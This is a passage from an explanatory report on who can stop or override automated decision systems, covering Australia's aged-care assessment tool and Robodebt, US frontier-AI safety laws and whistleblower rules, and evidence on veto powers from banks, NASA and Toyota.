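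HelloCare (2026), a news site for the aged care sector, reports that assessors had been told they could use their clinical judgment to depart from the tool's results, but that this option disappeared when the program launched. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended. Although she had the expertise to see the problem, she apparently had no say over the final version.

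By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that the government offered a concession in July, which critics found inadequate. Against the government's wishes, the Senate passed a bill under which such tools "must operate to support, not replace, professional judgement". The lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it.

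In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered this system unreasonably. The Ombudsman's office had relied on official assurances about Robodebt in 2017. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. In late November a Senate committee was still calling for a change in the law, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

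Kate Chaney MP thinks fixing one tool isn't enough. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill she introduced on September 7, which would require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions across the federal government and a quick right to review. The bill would also create a public register of automated systems under the Ombudsman, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

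Her bill would have helped the aged care assessors directly. It would have done less about Robodebt, because staff could already correct individual debts but the method itself needed stopping. A register might have made the method public sooner. Meanwhile, the government has proposed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, with a bill that would let computers make discretionary decisions. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that these decisions would be harder to review.

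### What AI companies have to do

Three American states regulate how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. But the law leaves each company to choose who makes that decision and how much risk is acceptable.

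A company's published framework can give an internal veto some legal weight. If the framework allows a safety officer to block a release and the chief executive ignores the officer's refusal, the company may have broken the law and could face a penalty of up to a million dollars. The company can avoid the violation by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

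New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, and from 2028 it will also be the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can report that a company ignored its own safety officer, but may do so months after the release.

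The federal government relies on promises from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On December 3, the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. According to Reuters, the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

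These deadlines cover whom the companies hire and what they write down. Each company apparently decides whether its safety team can hold back a model. The accord is "nonbinding", according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline faces little more than embarrassment. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The January standards could require each company to name someone with the authority to stop a release.

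### Protection for people who report or refuse

Whistleblower laws make employees more independent by protecting those who warn about a system, but they don't give employees the authority to stop it. SB 53 prohibits AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with the power to investigate, that the company has broken this law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

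The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only dangers on the same scale as in OpenAI's framework, such as more than 50 deaths from one incident. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off would have had trouble relying on it. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to anyone who reports a violation of the Act that they learned of through their work, which covers far more people and much smaller harms.

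Some older laws go further and protect workers who refuse. New York's labor law prohibits retaliation against a worker who refuses to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. US federal employees can refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. It is unclear whether an OMB memorandum counts as one of these, so an analyst who refused to run a model that violated the memorandum would be taking a risk.

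A protected refusal still removes only one person from the work, and the employer can assign a colleague instead. A report does not pause anything either. If an engineer in California uses the anonymous channel on a Monday to warn about a model due for release that Thursday, the company can release it on schedule and send her the first update a few weeks later.

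## What does evidence from banks, spaceflight and factories show about stop powers?

Banks, NASA and Toyota all have employees who can stop work that their colleagues want to continue. The best evidence that this helps comes from a European bank, where requiring a risk manager's approval for riskier mortgages cut defaults by more than half. Studies that compare whole banks disagree, partly because a bank that gives its risk staff a lot of power may be cautious in other ways too. NASA and Toyota each changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much their stop powers achieved.

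### Did stronger risk officers make banks safer?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. Using annual filings from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. It had six parts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer
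- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- their pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A statistical method called principal component analysis set the weight of each part, so the researchers didn't have to decide which mattered most.

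Their main measure of risk was the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 percent. Companies that had scored higher on the index the year before lost less on those days. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference, its losses shrank by about 13 percent, which would turn 4.7 percent into 4.1. Companies with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

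But the risk officers may not deserve the credit, because a cautious company might both avoid dangerous investments and hire a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this explanation. The companies that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years and didn't strengthen it more than other companies did.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried in several ways to rule out companies' own caution as the explanation. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture of caution, and accounted for its past losses. They also predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A company's own caution shouldn't affect what its peers did, so it shouldn't affect the predicted score either. Higher scores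 still went with lower risk. The method isn't perfect, since companies of similar size may have had other things in common, such as closer attention from regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in companies' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result.

The index also doesn't record whether anybody could stop a trade. A well-paid risk officer may have had that power, or may only have had influence over the chief executive.

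### What happened when the law required risk officers?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test because it forced some banks to create positions they had not chosen to have. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues found no evidence that either requirement changed how risky the banks were (*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*).

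*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study comparing banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one. The study also compared banks just above and below the $10 billion threshold, but too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to test the risk officers the same way. Of 120 versions of the analysis, 3 percent found significantly lower risk, 14 percent found significantly higher risk, and the rest found no clear effect. An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found that risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the new positions.

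A bank can obey such a law by appointing somebody and giving them little power. Banks that chose to have a strong risk officer may have given theirs more power, so both studies could be right. Ellul and Yerramilli may also have been measuring mostly how cautious the banks were. Even a bank with all the required positions can get into trouble. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when a trading strategy run from London lost $6 billion in 2012.

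*The Hazards of Expert Control*, a study by Frank Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung (Dobbin 2017), suggests that risk officers sometimes made things worse. After many banks appointed them around 2000, the banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared. The researchers propose that risk officers saw derivatives as a way to maximize returns for a given level of risk. They add that trading managers may have policed their own risks less once somebody else had the job, which they call "organizational licensing". According to the American Sociological Association, the officers also tried to shrink banks' safety margins because they believed the margins did nothing for shareholders.

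### A bank where risk managers could say no

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) avoids the problem of comparing different banks by analyzing about 76,000 mortgage applications at one major European bank from 2008 to 2011. The bank rewarded its loan officers for lending more, while risk managers received a fixed salary. The bank's software sorted applications into safer and riskier ones, using a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves, but the riskier ones also needed a risk manager's approval.

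In May 2009 the bank tightened the rule. Among loans worth 90 to 100 percent of the property, applicants with a rating of 6 or worse now needed a risk manager's approval, but those with a rating of 5 still didn't. The table shows how many of these loans defaulted within two years:

| | Rating 5 (safer) | Rating 6 (riskier) |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009, when neither needed approval | 9.36% | 14.15% |
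| From May 2009, when only rating 6 did | 4.36% | 2.54% |

Defaults fell in both groups, probably because the economy was recovering. But the riskier borrowers, who had defaulted more often than the safer ones before the change, defaulted less often than them afterwards. After allowing for other differences between the loans, Berg estimates that the approval requirement cut defaults by more than half.

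Some loan officers changed the figures they had entered so that an application no longer needed approval. When Berg used their original entries instead, the effect was only slightly smaller. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg, Puri and Rocholl later found widespread manipulation of this kind among loan officers whose pay depended on loan volume. Canada's release gate for government software has a similar weakness, because departments rate their own systems.

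Berg thinks the risk managers succeeded mainly because their incentives differed from the loan officers'. Greater knowledge probably doesn't explain their success, since they never met the applicants, worked from electronic files, and made about as much difference for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones. In slides for a talk on the study, Berg compares them to the devil's advocate, whose job in the Catholic Church was to argue against making someone a saint. The church rarely rejected a candidate, but everyone knew that somebody would look for weaknesses. The bank's risk managers similarly approved about 80 percent of the applications they saw, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that a veto is useless.

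This is the clearest evidence that a power to refuse can prevent harm, because the bank and its general culture were the same on both sides of the threshold. However, the rule simultaneously introduced a second opinion, a person with different incentives and a power to refuse, so the study can't show whether risk managers who could only advise would have done as well. The risk managers also refused one loan at a time, whereas an internal veto stops a whole system.

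### How bank validators restrict a model

Large banks also employ validators, who check the statistical models that their colleagues use to set prices or estimate losses. Validators examine a model's design and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and monitor it after launch. Suppose a validator finds that the developers built a mortgage model using only years when house prices rose. If the bank's policy gives her the power, she could reject the model, or allow it only for small loans and have staff assess large ones by hand until the developers fix it.

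American regulators no longer say explicitly that she should have this power. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, calls for "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". It mentions limiting a model's use mainly as an option to consider when a bank needs the model before validation is complete.

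The 2011 guidance it replaced was firmer. Under the version published by the FDIC (2024), another bank regulator, control staff "should have the authority to restrict the use of models", and a bank should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix. Frequent overrides were also considered a sign that a model may need rebuilding. Allegheny County, by contrast, kept its score threshold despite hundreds of overrides.

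The new guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI, simple arithmetic and most software that only follows fixed rules, so it wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's averaging. Neither version contains figures on how often validators refuse a model or whether their refusals reduce losses.

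### NASA's separate technical authority

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not try to get them. The damaged wing failed when the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

The official investigation found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money. It recommended that a separate technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, decide whether a program could depart from a technical requirement. NASA adopted a version of this. A program manager who wants an exception now needs agreement from engineering, safety or medical authorities outside the program's chain of command, and a dispute can go up to NASA's administrator.

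In 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" can hold the launch. Scolese and O'Connor objected at a review before that poll, where Griffin could overrule them, but everyone knew who had objected and who had overruled them.

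The shuttle's later record can't show whether the new authority made it safer. The shuttles flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about 68 percent. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which may have helped more than any change in who could object.

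### What Toyota's cord can and can't catch

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. Workers can therefore raise an alarm over something small without costing the company much.

The most informative comparison is a car plant in Fremont, California, which General Motors closed in 1982 after years of poor quality and labor disputes. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984 and rehired many of the same workers, and it soon became known for high quality. This suggests that the way managers ran the old plant had been a large part of the problem. But Toyota introduced the cord that workers could pull to stop the line along with new training, teamwork and a commitment to avoid layoffs, so the plant's success is evidence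 for these changes combined. The greater job security may have made workers willing to use the cord.

The cord also works only for faults that someone on the line can see. A worker can notice a badly fitted door, but if the design is wrong, workers may all install the part correctly and have no reason to pull the cord. Michigan's unemployment staff were in a similar position when they correctly applied rules that could not establish fraud.

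### How much would authority add?

A calculation with invented figures shows why giving someone authority to stop a system may be less effective than it sounds. Suppose an organization is using a flawed system. Its staff have a 0.6 chance of detecting the flaw and, if they do, a 0.7 chance of detecting it in time. If they are in time, there is a 0.5 chance that they have the authority to stop the system. If they have that authority, there is a 0.6 chance that they withstand pressure to keep the system running.

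These are conditional probabilities, meaning that each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying them gives the chance that the staff stop the system:

| Invented scenario | Detect | In time | Authority | Withstand pressure | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12.6% |
| Full authority | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 25.2% |
| Full authority, but more pressure | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 12.6% |
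| Full authority and better detection | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 33.6% |

Full authority doubles the chance of a stop, but the flawed system still goes unstopped about three times out of four. The third row shows that the gain could disappear. Executives can ignore an adviser, but they have to persuade or threaten someone who holds a veto, so pressure on that person may well be greater. Authority could also improve detection if people look harder for problems they can act on.

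Staff will sometimes mistakenly stop a good system. Suppose an organization has 100 systems, 20 of them flawed, and that full authority raises the share of good systems its staff stop from 2 to 4 percent. On average, they would stop about 2.5 more flawed systems and 1.6 more good ones. That is worthwhile unless a mistaken stop does over one and a half times as much harm as leaving a flawed system running. If only five of the 100 were flawed, staff with full authority would stop about 0.6 more flawed systems and 1.9 more good ones. Full authority would then be worthwhile only if leaving a flawed system running did roughly three or more times as much harm as a mistaken stop. An organization that already builds its systems carefully therefore has less to gain from a veto.

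### The case against strong vetoes

Vetoes cause delay, which can do harm. The risk managers in Berg's study usually answered within a day or two, which a house buyer can tolerate, but hospital patients might die while a committee debates whether to switch a useful alarm back on. A veto can also be partial or temporary. The holder could restrict a system to the cases where it works, or impose a short pause that lapses unless they give reasons to extend it.

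A veto-holder may also refuse too much, because other people notice the disasters a veto-holder allows but seldom the benefits a veto prevents. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by the evidence available at the time instead of by how it turned out. The bank in Berg's study had a cruder solution, an informal understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications. That discourages needless refusals, but it could also push a manager who has refused many applications in a month to approve a bad loan at the end of it.

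Berg estimates that the bank's refusals were worthwhile because the rejected loans would probably have lost money. He puts their default rate at 15 percent over two years, although his own formula gives 10 percent. His conclusion probably holds at the lower rate too. If 5 percent of the loans defaulted each year and the bank recovered roughly 69 percent of the money on those, it would have lost about 1.5 percent a year to defaults, more than its margin of about 1 percent.

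People with veto power can come to share the goals of those they are supposed to restrain, as the risk officers who favored derivatives apparently did. Paying and funding them separately reduces this danger. In Berg's study, each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager, which could easily have made the risk managers too friendly, but they still prevented many defaults. Their fixed salaries may have helped.

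A veto can also give everyone else an excuse. When too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed "a failure of risk management" rather than the loan officers who had proposed them. An engineer might test a model less carefully if a safety officer will take the blame for approving it. The 2011 guidance dealt with this by keeping business units responsible for the models they used, whatever the validators decided. In Berg's study, any loss of care among loan officers was too small to cancel out the benefit of the approvals.

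### Why software is different

A bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay, so it can tell whether its risk managers chose well, at least on the loans they approved. An agency that falsely accuses someone of fraud may never find out. Many people accused by Michigan's software missed the deadline to appeal, and a manager looking at the figures could have assumed they didn't appeal because they were guilty.

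An organization that stops a decision system may also need another way to make the decisions. A rocket launch can wait, and a factory can fix a door and restart the same line, but a welfare office still has to decide who gets paid. The caseworkers who replace the software may be slower or more biased, as they seem to have been in Amsterdam. Anyone with a veto over such a system needs a tested fallback, or colleagues will have a good reason to resist every stop.

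The biggest difference between these organizations and the Michigan agency is who suffers from the mistakes. A bank loses money on a bad mortgage, Toyota has to repair a faulty car, and the loss of a shuttle was a disaster for NASA, so their managers had strong reasons of their own to want someone who could say no. Michigan's software brought in extra money for the agency, while the people it wrongly accused bore most of the harm. An analyst who stopped it in 2013 would have protected strangers but reduced her employer's income.
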